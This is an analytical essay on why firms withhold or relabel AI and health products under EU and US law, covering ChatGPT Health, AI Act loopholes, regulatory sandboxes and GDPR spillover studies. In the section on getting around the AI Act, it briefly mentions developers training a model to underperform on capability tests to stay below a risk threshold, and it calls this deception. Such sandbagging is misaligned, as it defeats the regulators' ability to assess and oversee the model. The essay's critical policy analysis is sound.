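Device law is the explanation that would matter most for legal class. Nordberg, Holmberg and de Heer, three lawyers at Lund University, argue in *When AI Becomes a Health Advisor* that the product plainly meets the EU's definition of a medical device. OpenAI states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and they suspect that the company chose this wording to stay out of device law and, with it, the AI Act's high-risk class. But OpenAI also invites users to compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones, and offering this in a tab named Health is much better evidence of a medical purpose than a general chat window answering the same question. If the product is a device, OpenAI would probably need a notified body's approval before selling it in the EU.

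The legal question is similar in the United States, where the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* points out that a maker's own claims are not enough to escape FDA regulation. Since the exclusion for decision support does not cover advice to patients, OpenAI's American position depends on the wellness policy, or on regulators accepting that the product has no medical purpose. But FDA published relaxed guidance the day before ChatGPT Health launched, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health, Wants Access to Your Medical Records* quotes Commissioner Makary's assurance that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation.

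Device law may not be the whole explanation. Britain's older rules might put a symptom adviser in Class I, where the maker checks its own product, yet OpenAI excluded Britain as well as the EU. Australia also regulates software as a medical device, but it was not on the January list of exclusions. Its regulator told Information Age (*Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?*) that it monitors the market for new products that may be devices.

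The AI Act is a weaker explanation. It is not British or Swiss law, and in January 2026 its high-risk duties for medical devices were more than a year away. Its duties on general-purpose models already apply to the model behind ordinary ChatGPT, which Europeans can use. The Decoder's *Dr. ChatGPT is now officially in as OpenAI launches dedicated health section* says a consumer health chat would probably become high-risk only if the EU first treated it as device software, so this explanation depends mostly on device law.

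Rules on health data fit the January list better. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* notes that European authorities examine transfers of such data to the United States especially strictly, and that Switzerland and Britain have similar standards. The three excluded territories do have similar data laws. Théodore Christakis, in *The health AI agent rush*, also blames the data links, which he thinks raise issues under the GDPR, device law and the AI Act all at once. But OpenAI could ask Europeans for explicit consent, since it already asks Americans to opt in. It was also willing to admit users in Brazil, whose data law resembles the GDPR. Data law therefore raises the cost and risk of a European launch but doesn't forbid it.

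The third explanation is practical, since OpenAI's January partner for medical records, b.well, connects to American health care providers, and the July version relies on US hospitals' record systems. This cannot explain January, when people in other countries could join the waitlist without any record links. It explains July better, because by then OpenAI had rebuilt the product around linked data. Still, Apple Health works on iPhones in many countries, so OpenAI could have offered a version that used only Apple Health data.

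OpenAI seems to launch products that link personal accounts first in the United States, where it has partners, whatever their legal class. Its Finances feature, which links bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT, is not a medical device. In October 2026 OpenAI was extending it to more users, again only in the United States, according to *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), the Croatian edition of its release notes. Other companies do much the same. Christakis counts five health products launched between January and March 2026, by OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity, and describes all of them as limited to the United States, although OpenAI's waitlist was wider than that.

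Data law, perhaps together with device law, is therefore the most plausible reason for excluding Europe in January. The present restriction is probably due at least as much to American partners and ordinary launch habits. ChatGPT Health is a good example of a firm withholding a product, but it is doubtful that a device class was the cause.

### The displacement problem

The displacement problem is that when the law, or a firm's reading of it, keeps a health product out of a country, people there can still ask an ordinary chatbot about their health. Someone in Lyon or Leeds can still describe a symptom to it or upload a blood test. OpenAI says the number of people asking ChatGPT health questions each week rose from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July.

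The January version of ChatGPT Health had protections that the ordinary chatbot lacked. OpenAI stored health chats and files separately, gave them their own memory and extra encryption, and promised not to train its foundation models on them. Apps that connected to the health area had to pass an additional security review. Excluded users did not get these protections by default. If the product had entered the EU as a medical device, its maker would also have had to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to authorities. The maker of a general chatbot outside device law has no such duty, so when excluded users take their health questions there instead, regulators may learn less about any harm that results.

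A US lawsuit illustrates the mismatch. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, a man in Florida alleges that dangerous advice from ChatGPT in 2025 delayed his care for a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. He asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health, which did not exist at the time of the advice, until independent evaluators find it safe. If the court agreed, Americans, like Europeans, would have access to the product that allegedly did the harm but not to the one labelled for health.

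If excluded users had behaved like people with access, they would have lost the product's protections in fewer than three in ten of their health conversations. OpenAI reported in July that, among people with access to the January version, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the dedicated area. Fierce Healthcare quotes an OpenAI employee who described the figure as a share of users, not conversations, but either way most people did not change their habits. The true share of conversations affected might be smaller, because people who join a waitlist for a health tool are probably keener on it than most. Nobody has measured what people in the excluded countries did.

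OpenAI responded by dropping the separate space. Since July the added protections have followed the linked data, so ChatGPT treats an American who asks about chest pain without linking anything roughly the same as a European. The terms for linked data have also loosened. In July ChatGPT asked permission by default before using linked data. For links made since September, the default is the user's general setting for add-ons, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. Faisal also reports that, since the November expansion, the user's training setting has applied to conversations that draw on linked data. OpenAI had promised in July never to train its foundation models on those conversations, so this would be a significant retreat if the report is right.

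These changes weaken Christakis's claim that the users whom data law protects best cannot get the most private chatbot feature. The feature's protections are promises that the company can revise, and it did so within a year. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health care providers and insurers but not consumer products such as this one. A European who types the same facts into the ordinary chatbot has fewer technical safeguards but more enforceable rights.

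The exclusion also has a clinical drawback. OpenAI's improvements to its models reach users everywhere, including better recognition of emergencies, which the company says its newest models get right more than 99% of the time in its own tests. But a chatbot that does not know a person's medicines or allergies can give advice that is sensible in general and dangerous for that person. Christakis cites research that treats access to medical history as a safety requirement for this reason. Withholding the product avoids the privacy risk of linked records but leaves in place some medical risk that they would remove.

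Christakis proposes that companies first offer a protected space for health conversations everywhere, without data links, and then add the links where the law permits. The first step, Christakis argues, would raise no new legal obstacle because it only adds privacy to something people already do. That is probably true under data law but less certain under device law, where a space advertised for understanding test results might count as a medical device with or without linked records. A company could avoid this by offering the same protections as a private mode for any sensitive subject and making no health claim. Device law would then create an odd incentive to leave out the word "health".

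### Other features that arrived late

Apple, Google and Meta have all released AI features later in Europe than elsewhere. The table gives one case for each of the main legal causes and two involving data law.

| Feature | First release | Release in the EU | Law concerned | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm analysis on the Apple Watch | US, December 2018 | March 2019, in most member states | Medical device law | The same function, with the CE mark |
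| Google's Bard chatbot | About 180 countries, May 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR | More transparency and user controls |
| Meta AI, an assistant inside Meta's apps | US, September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR | Text chat only at first |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | US, October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act | Largely the same features, in more languages |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | No licence for EU developers | Meta cited unpredictable regulation | Text-only models |

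Only the Apple Watch function depended on the legal class of the product itself. Its software sorts heartbeat recordings into categories such as normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation, which makes it a medical device. Apple obtained FDA authorisation in September 2018, released the function in December and turned it on in 19 European countries, including Britain and Switzerland, less than four months later. Australians waited until May 2021, though the watches were the same everywhere. In this case the strict class delayed the function, and people in each country got it after the checks their law required.

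In June 2024 Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for delaying Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant tools, in the EU. The act is a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs, and Apple argued that this could weaken its users' privacy and security. The legal class that mattered here was the platform's, not the AI system's. The European Commission had designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the law, but not the Mac's. Mac owners in the EU could therefore use the tools from October 2024, with the language set to American English, while iPhone owners there waited five more months. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's statement as an admission that the tools would restrict competition. A company that blames a law for a delay may also be campaigning against that law, so its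 account needs checking against what it does on platforms the law does not cover.

Data law caused the clearest delays of AI assistants. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, said in June 2023 that Google had not given it an assessment of Bard's effects on privacy. Google released Bard in the EU a month later, after making the changes shown in the table, and agreed to report to the commission three months after the release. In June 2024 the commission asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta delayed its assistant's European launch by nine months, then released a reduced version built on a model it had not trained on EU users' data. Neither intervention depended on the AI's risk class, because the GDPR applies to personal data in any kind of system.

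The Llama case comes closest to a permanent split. Meta's licence for the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU, and the licence for Llama 4 repeated the exclusion in April 2025. Neither licence set an end date for it. Europeans could still use products that other firms had built on these models. The exclusion was therefore another form of displacement, because the models still processed Europeans' pictures, but the EU developers best placed to test them locally could not legally examine or adapt them.

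### Telling a delay from a split

Defenders of the Brussels effect can reply that most of these cases ended in a release that complied with the law. Bard arrived after two months and Apple Intelligence after five, and the Apple Watch function arrived with the authorisation European law required. On this reading, withholding is a stage in compliance, and strict law does affect the product once the firm returns. Bard is the best example, since Google changed what it told users and what they could control. But the examples come from companies that could afford to return and were famous enough for newspapers to follow. If a small firm never enters a market, there is no release date from which to measure a delay.

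A late release also does not mean that a firm ends up offering the same product everywhere. Meta's assistant reached the EU late and in a reduced form, so the European version still differed from the one sold elsewhere. Convergence can be checked by comparing the functions and safeguards of the European version with those of the version sold in other countries a year later.

Some evidence can distinguish the two outcomes before a release. A firm that intends to return will usually start work that a regulator or partner can confirm, such as an application to a notified body, a device registration, a data protection assessment or a contract with a local supplier of records. A published release date is useful evidence only if the firm has met earlier ones. The Lund lawyers took OpenAI's "coming weeks" as a sign of a global launch before the spring of 2026, but that launch had not happened by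 late November. If new functions reach the excluded region with shorter and shorter delays, the firm is probably learning to comply, but if they keep accumulating elsewhere, the split is becoming established.

It is too early to call ChatGPT Health's absence from Europe permanent. The product has been on general release in the United States for a little over four months, and Apple Intelligence took slightly longer than that to reach European iPhones. But the trend is not encouraging, because since July OpenAI has extended the product to Android phones, its desktop app and Dots, an assistant that sends reminders based on linked health data, but only for people in the United States.

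## The view that firms choose the label and the regulator

A firm that withholds a product from a strict market loses its sales there. It may be able to keep those sales and still avoid the strict rules by changing the product's legal class or the authority that applies the rules. Lawyers call both moves regulatory arbitrage, which means using differences between rules to lower the cost of obeying them.

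A firm that shops for a forum leaves its product as it is, and somebody still examines it, though perhaps leniently. A firm that relabels changes the product's claims or functions and may avoid any outside examination before sale, but the product may become safer if the firm removes a risky function along with the words that described it. Regulators can discourage forum shopping by agreeing on a common practice. Relabelling works even within one country, so the remedy is to define classes by what products do.

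### Why both moves are cheap for software

A maker of physical goods usually has to redesign a product or move a factory to change how the law treats the product. A software firm can switch off a function for one country, or set up a company and servers abroad and serve the same customers over the internet. Where the class depends on the purpose the firm claims, changing one sentence on its website may be enough.

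The savings can be large. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a firm selling one global version built to the strict rules earned 86.5. If it could escape the strict class by rewording alone, without losing any customers, it would earn the full 100.

Relabelling a product can lose customers, though. The symptom adviser can hardly drop its claim, and some buyers insist on a regulated product, as Britain's health service did with scribes. Relabelling therefore loses the fewest customers for products whose users don't need the claim, such as general chatbots and wellness apps.

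### Three ways around the AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, list ways firms might avoid the AI Act without breaking it. They borrow the legal term "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and costs less than compliance. They sort these strategies by how much of the Act the firm escapes. A firm can put its system outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or move into a category with lighter duties.

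Their main example of escaping the scope is a human "wrapper". With the job screener, an employer in Lyon might hire a recruitment agency in Toronto. The agency's software ranks 500 applicants on Canadian servers, and a recruiter there reads the ranking and emails a shortlist of ten to Lyon. The agency can then argue that only a human decision reached the EU. But people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so the shortlist may repeat the errors in the ranking.

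The Act's drafters anticipated much of this. Article 2 covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) if people use the system's output in the EU. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the article's current wording. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the prevention of circumvention as a reason, but it refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which is narrower. The Toronto agency does intend its work for Lyon, but a court would still have to decide whether the EU employer uses the ranking or only the recruiter's shortlist. The Act's definition of an AI system counts recommendations as outputs, so the agency could not easily argue that advice falls outside the law. If the employer ran the screener itself, the Act would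 cover it as a deployer in the EU, wherever the servers were.

Moving servers is a weak defence on its own. Yew and colleagues describe a case where Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state. Enforcement is the harder problem for the output clause, because a French inspector would first have to learn that an email from Toronto was based on an AI system's ranking.

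Firms can also use the Act's exemption for systems and models that serve only scientific research. A company might build a diagnostic model as research, without the Act's controls on data, and later use the dataset in a commercial product. The product would have to comply once the company sold it, but by then it may be impossible to trace where the data came from. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. They also worry about the exemption for open-source AI, since a firm could publish a model without the safety filters that other companies would need to use it responsibly. That exemption does not cover high-risk systems, and its version for general-purpose models excludes those with systemic risk, the class with the most demanding rules.

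Changing category is closest to ordinary relabelling. The Act treats software for evaluating students as high-risk, so a firm might sell its exam grader as a general-purpose assistant. This works only if the firm avoids promoting it for grading, because the Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from promotional material and sales statements. If a school still used the assistant for grading, the provider's testing duties could fall on the school, which is much less able than the developer to carry them out.

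Two other examples from Yew and colleagues are weaker. They suggest that a customer could adapt a high-risk system through written prompts instead of further training, and so avoid a "substantial modification" that would make the customer the provider. But the Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, and a prompt can do either. They also suggest that a developer could train a model to do badly on capability tests so that it stays below the systemic-risk class. They compare this to Volkswagen's defeat devices, which lowered emissions during tests. Those devices were illegal, and a developer that secretly rigged its tests would probably be deceiving the regulator, which would not meet their own requirement that the conduct be lawful.

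Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation of firms taking the opportunities they list. Most of the high-risk duties that firms might want to avoid do not apply until December 2027 or later. They recommend that lawmakers state explicitly that wrapped systems are covered, and that independent assessors replace some self-assessment. The 2026 amendments moved the other way on one point. Under a recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, whether a component has a safety function depends on its purpose "as determined by the provider", though an exception for components whose failure would endanger people limits this.

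### Whether a disclaimer is enough

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, student fellow Quincy Martin and law student Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device, even though OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. US device law depends on intended use, but FDA may infer that use from any relevant source, including a product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its customers' behaviour. If one function is intended for diagnosis, FDA may regulate the product even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle. Martin and Peile argue that because OpenAI knows people tell ChatGPT about their symptoms, a design that does not stop them is evidence that OpenAI intends this use.

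The first two steps are sound, and they show that a disclaimer alone does not keep a product out of device law. The third is too broad, because millions of people also ask ordinary chatbots and search engines about their symptoms. If failing to prevent a known use showed intent, those would be medical devices too. The comparison of laboratory results that OpenAI advertises is better evidence of intent.

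A disclaimer may count for more in Europe, where the maker's own documents are the main evidence of purpose, but even there a firm cannot disclaim diagnosis in its terms and promise it in an advertisement. In either system, a disclaimer is most convincing when the product's design changes to match it, for instance so that the product declines to name a likely disease and directs the user to a doctor. If the product is unchanged, the disclaimer protects the firm only as long as the regulator chooses not to challenge it.

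### Choosing an authority inside the EU

In the EU, many bodies apply the same rules, and a product that satisfies one body can usually be sold in every member state. This makes the EU a natural place for forum shopping.

The maker of a medical device in Class IIa or above may apply to any notified body qualified for that type of product. Notified bodies charge for their work and compete for clients, which gives them some reason to be accommodating. The device regulation limits this choice by barring a manufacturer from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and requiring it to disclose earlier refusals. If the manufacturer and the notified body disagree about the product's class, the authority in the manufacturer's home country decides, so the choice of home country can matter too. Makers of most Annex III systems, including systems that screen job applicants, assess their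 own compliance with the AI Act, so they have no outside examiner to choose before sale.

Once an AI system is on sale, national authorities take over its supervision. A firm cannot avoid a strict authority just by basing itself in another country, because each authority can act against AI systems on its own country's market. But the authorities will differ in money and skill, and a firm may launch first where it expects the least scrutiny.

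Regulatory sandboxes offer the most open choice. In a sandbox, a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016. The AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one for AI. The deadline has moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline with updates to October 2026.

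Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that firms may engage in "sandbox arbitrage" by applying to the sandbox with the easiest reputation. Participation is voluntary, and the Act leaves much of the design to each country. The Commission's detailed rules were late, and sandbox staff will have to decide open questions, such as what counts as adequate protection of fundamental rights, before technical standards settle them. Countries also want to attract AI companies. The risk is greater where officials depend on firms for technical information. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a note for the European Parliament, raises the same concern and connects it to unequal resources.

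The EU AI Act's remedy for sandbox shopping could make it worse. Article 58 requires the Commission to set common principles and to ensure that participation in any national sandbox has the same legal effects across the EU. A draft regulation published on Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, also aims for common interpretation and mutual recognition of results. Firms would have no reason to shop around if all sandboxes became equally strict, but if only the legal effects become equal, a lenient sandbox becomes more valuable because its results count across the EU.

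For now, firms gain only modest benefits from joining a sandbox. Ahern points out that a firm leaves with a report on what it tested and learned, which authorities and notified bodies must take into account when assessing it. The report does not create a presumption that the product complies. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from fines under the AI Act, but they remain liable to anyone they injure. Some firms may stay away for fear of revealing trade secrets or faults. Others want a place. Spain, which opened the first AI Act sandbox, received 44 applications and admitted 12. These figures don't show whether firms were seeking leniency, because they had no other AI Act sandbox to choose from at the time.

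Governments have since begun to coordinate sandboxes more generally. The Commission proposed a recommendation in September 2026, and Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees this non-binding text as an attempt to simplify regulation from below. Member states agreed common principles in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles allow temporary exemptions from some legal requirements, which AI Act sandboxes generally cannot grant. Exemptions would give firms a much stronger reason to compare countries.

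### When one approval eases the next

Outside the EU, one country's approval rarely counts automatically in another. Many regulators instead accept another regulator's approval as evidence for their own, a practice called reliance. Australia's device regulator, for example, accepts evidence from FDA and EU notified bodies, among others, whereas FDA conducts its own review regardless of what other countries have decided.

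Regulators often rely on each other's reviews in only one direction, so the order in which a firm seeks approvals affects their total cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a US review costs 8, a full Australian review costs 9, and an Australian review that relies on US clearance costs 3. A firm that starts in the United States pays 11, and one that starts in Australia pays 17. If firms choose the cheaper order, the first regulator gains influence well beyond its own country. Later regulators can learn from the product's early use, but they may also repeat the first one's mistakes. Researchers can use US and Australian device registers to check which order firms choose.

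Reliance also gives firms a reason not to relabel. A company that sells a heart-risk score in the United States under FDA's enforcement discretion has no clearance to show an Australian regulator, so the lighter classification saves money at home but makes the next market more expensive to enter. A firm that plans to sell widely may therefore prefer the stricter classification from the start. The theory of convergence predicts a similar choice, but for a different reason.

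Reliance is popular partly because full harmonisation has proved difficult. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, recall that an international effort to harmonise medical device rules began in 1992 and failed to produce a common regime in twenty years. A country that relies on another's review can save money and still keep the right to change its decision later.

### The case for letting firms choose

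Some people do not see these choices as a problem. If firms can go elsewhere, a regulator with slow procedures or pointless paperwork loses them and has a reason to improve. Countries that try different rules also produce evidence about which ones work, which is the advantage Crum sees in experimentalist governance. Yew and colleagues concede that exploitable loopholes sometimes lead to socially useful innovation. For instance, a company that trains a smaller model to stay under a computing threshold may discover a cheaper way to build a good one.

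Evidence from financial technology gives this defence some support. Ahern cites studies that found more venture investment after countries introduced financial sandboxes. But investment measures what firms want, and Ahern also notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes are effective.

The main weakness of the defence is that the firm chooses the regulator and other people bear much of the harm. A patient in Poland did not pick the assessor that approved a diagnostic tool, and often cannot tell whether that assessor was strict. Competition between regulators improves rules for the firms that choose among them, and it can protect patients only if something stops regulators from competing on leniency.

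### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, first published their idea for a system meant to supply that protection. In their "regulatory markets", governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every AI company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and switch. The regulators compete on price, efficiency and testing technology, while the government's required outcomes are supposed to fix the level of safety.

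Under the proposal, governments test each private regulator before licensing it, audit its results afterwards, and can suspend or revoke its licence. They can also cap its market share and make switching easy, so that no regulator becomes too important to punish. Hadfield and Clark expect rivals to expose cheating. They also say a government might need to oversee only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies.

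Licensed private regulators could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Some audit training data, some test results statistically and one uses panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts and sets its own targets. A company can enter three countries through one regulator if that regulator is licensed in all three, though it may still have to meet different targets. This would reduce duplicate testing of the same AI system without requiring countries to classify it the same way.

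Critics of such schemes fear a race to the bottom, in which regulators lower their demands to win clients. Hadfield and Clark take this danger seriously and give two examples. Credit rating agencies, usually paid by the firms they rated, failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis. The law shielded them from liability, and no government formally oversaw them. US aviation officials relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work before the 737 MAX crashes and had too little money to oversee it properly. Hadfield and Clark conclude that their model cannot work unless governments pay for expert supervision and are willing to withdraw licences. Crypto licensing and shadow banks offer more direct tests of whether a race to the bottom occurs.

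Regulators' results are also hardest to measure where AI could do the most damage. Governments can compare regulators by counting car accidents over a year or two, but not by counting biological attacks that AI models assisted, because they hope the number is zero for every regulator. For this risk, Hadfield and Clark propose that a group of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe from such misuse. The limit on leniency would then depend on those experts' judgement. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI. A private regulator with only two possible clients would be under pressure to keep both.

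## Is it cheaper to build once? Evidence from privacy law

The best-studied example of one service facing different rules for different users comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. From that day, many websites owed strict duties to some visitors and almost none to others. Researchers could check whether the sites gave the same protections to visitors who had no legal right to them. If building once is cheaper, most sites should have done so.

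The GDPR lets people see the data a company holds about them, correct it, have it deleted and move it to another service. Companies must also have a legal basis for using the data, such as consent. US federal law has no general equivalent, so an American's rights depend mostly on what each company promises in its privacy policy.

Whether the GDPR protects a user depends on where both the company and the user are. A company based in the EU owes GDPR duties to its users wherever they live. A company based elsewhere owes them only to people in the EU, and only if it offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour. The clearest test of convergence is therefore how a non-EU company treats its non-EU users, such as an American website's American visitors.

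### What companies promise

*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, using up to one copy of each policy a week. Of these websites, 357 were popular American sites run by companies outside the EU, and the rest were German and British sites for comparison. Between April and July 2018, the American policies grew by about 17% and the European ones by about 60%.

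Longer privacy policies did not always give Americans more rights. Pinterest showed everyone the same new text, but it limited the rights to see, correct and delete data to users in Europe. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites and did not change the American one. Airbnb first let any user ask it to erase personal data, then changed the wording in January 2019 to cover only "certain jurisdictions".

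Frankenreiter had coders check 150 American sites against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the sites promised European users more than half of the nine, but only ten of those 52 promised as much to Americans. Privacy professionals whom Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that companies honour rights they promise only to Europeans for everyone without saying so.

A second study seems to contradict this. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same privacy policy on their US and EU websites, and they attribute this to the cost of following different standards within one firm. The sample included 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two scholars. Many of the firms had revised their American policies in ways that seemed to follow the GDPR, such as promising to tell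 users about security breaches.

The two results are closer than they look. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 American sites also treated both groups alike, but at least 82 of those promised neither group more than half of the nine requirements. Many probably had little European business and no reason to change. The 75% figure is the share of firms that use one text, which can still contain Europe-only rights, as Pinterest's does. So uniform policies are common, but uniformly strict ones are much rarer. Davis also says in the interview that compliance with the GDPR is imperfect even in the EU.

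### Why some firms extend the rights

If sites extended rights mainly to avoid the cost of running two versions, those with many European visitors would do it more often. Large sites would do it less often, because they can spread the fixed cost of a second version over more users, as in the earlier arithmetic.

Frankenreiter tested this on the 70 American sites that had strengthened privacy protection for any group of users. The share of European visitors made no reliable difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. A shopping site with 22 million monthly visits had an estimated chance of about 24% of adopting one stricter policy for all users, compared with 40% for one with 113 million visits and 81% for a dating or adult site with 22 million.

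There is no obvious reason why two versions would be more expensive for dating sites than for shops, but dating sites' customers care a great deal about privacy. Frankenreiter suspects that firms extend rights to attract customers, and that the largest firms may also hope to deflect regulators at home. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that the strongest predictor was a physical presence in the EU, which may mean that European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. Large firms are more likely to have European offices, so the two findings may partly describe the same companies. Seventy sites are too few to separate these explanations.

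A firm's motive for applying one country's rules elsewhere affects which rules spread. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter points out that if firms do this because building once is cheaper, European limits on speech might spread as readily as better privacy. A firm that wants to please its customers will extend only the protections they value, and mostly those they can see.

### What websites do

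In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) measured what websites did rather than what they promised in their privacy policies. When a web page loads, it often requests content from other companies' servers, such as those of advertising networks and analytics services, and each request can pass on data about the visitor. They counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018, and how many of those domains answered with a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same device later. The table shows the change immediately after the GDPR took effect.

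| Company based | Visitors | GDPR applies | Websites | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | 21,527 | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | 7,600 | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | 12,973 | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | 68,567 | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is evidence of a weak Brussels effect. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains each, so a 2.2% fall means about one fewer domain for every three sites. By November 2018, these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR.

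Some of them may also have acted out of caution. Peukert and colleagues inferred each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic, so a few sites in the last row probably had European visitors and feared that the law covered them. The study has no group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced, so it is hard to rule out other causes.

Studies of privacy policies and studies of data flows can disagree even when both are accurate, because a firm can change one without the other. A site can drop a tracking tool for every visitor without updating its policy, or promise Americans the right to delete their data while keeping all its trackers. The studies can also differ in timing. Frankenreiter's coders compared policies from April and October 2018, so their comparison would not show a dip in tracking over the summer.

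Large sites were more likely to promise everyone the same rights in one study, but in the other, most of the fall in tracking came from less popular sites, and the thousand most popular barely changed. A large firm can pay lawyers and build consent screens to keep its trackers lawful, but a small site may find it cheapest to remove them.

A company may also fail to do what its policy promises. Facebook gave users worldwide a policy modelled on the GDPR, but its handling of consent for face recognition was part of the conduct behind its $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. The commission can act against companies that break their own privacy policies, so a voluntary promise to Americans can become legally enforceable, although the commission, not the user, decides whether to enforce it.

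### Apps that disappeared

Strict laws can also affect people elsewhere by removing products altogether. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that launches of new apps then fell by 47%. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

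Most of the apps that left had few users, and they held about 3.3% of the market, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the paper. Janßen and colleagues think the apps that were never launched hurt consumers more than the exits did, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed. They estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. Apps also became less intrusive, partly because of a trend that had begun before the GDPR.

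A reply, *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, attributes much of the exit to Google, which had announced that apps must support recent versions of Android and was removing low-quality and outdated ones. In late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, more than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable fall in its number of apps. The reply also notes that Europe supplied less than 18% of Google Play's revenue in 2018, so a typical developer who found the GDPR too expensive would have done better to withhold an app from Europe than to withdraw it everywhere.

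This criticism is convincing for exits but weaker for launches. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up cannot be the cause. The fall began before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers anticipated the law or because the market was cooling for other reasons. The one-third figure probably overstates the GDPR's effect, and the fall in launches deserves more weight.

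### Three decisions in 2018

The week the GDPR took effect, Microsoft (2018) said it would give the law's main rights to all its consumer customers worldwide. By September more than two million Americans had used its privacy tools, and Microsoft stressed that the law had not required the extension. The company had lobbied for a US privacy law since 2005. Its lobbying fits Vogel's account of the carmakers, who wanted national rules once they had met California's, though it began long before the GDPR.

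Facebook's users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have covered almost 1.9 billion of them. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* reported that the company was moving 1.5 billion members in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America off that contract. Facebook replied that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, whichever company a user had a contract with. According to SBS News' *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law* (2018), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had promised to apply the EU law worldwide "in spirit" but had not committed to it as a global standard.

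Some American newspapers withdrew instead. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, then under the same owner, blocked readers in Europe from the day the GDPR took effect. *USA Today* offered Europeans a separate, stripped-down site without its usual trackers.

| Company | Users in the EU | Users outside the EU | What users outside the EU could rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GDPR rights | The same rights | The company's promise |
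| Facebook | GDPR rights | Largely the same policy | The company's promise, in place of Irish terms |
| *Los Angeles Times*, *Chicago Tribune* | No access | No change | US law and the papers' own policies |

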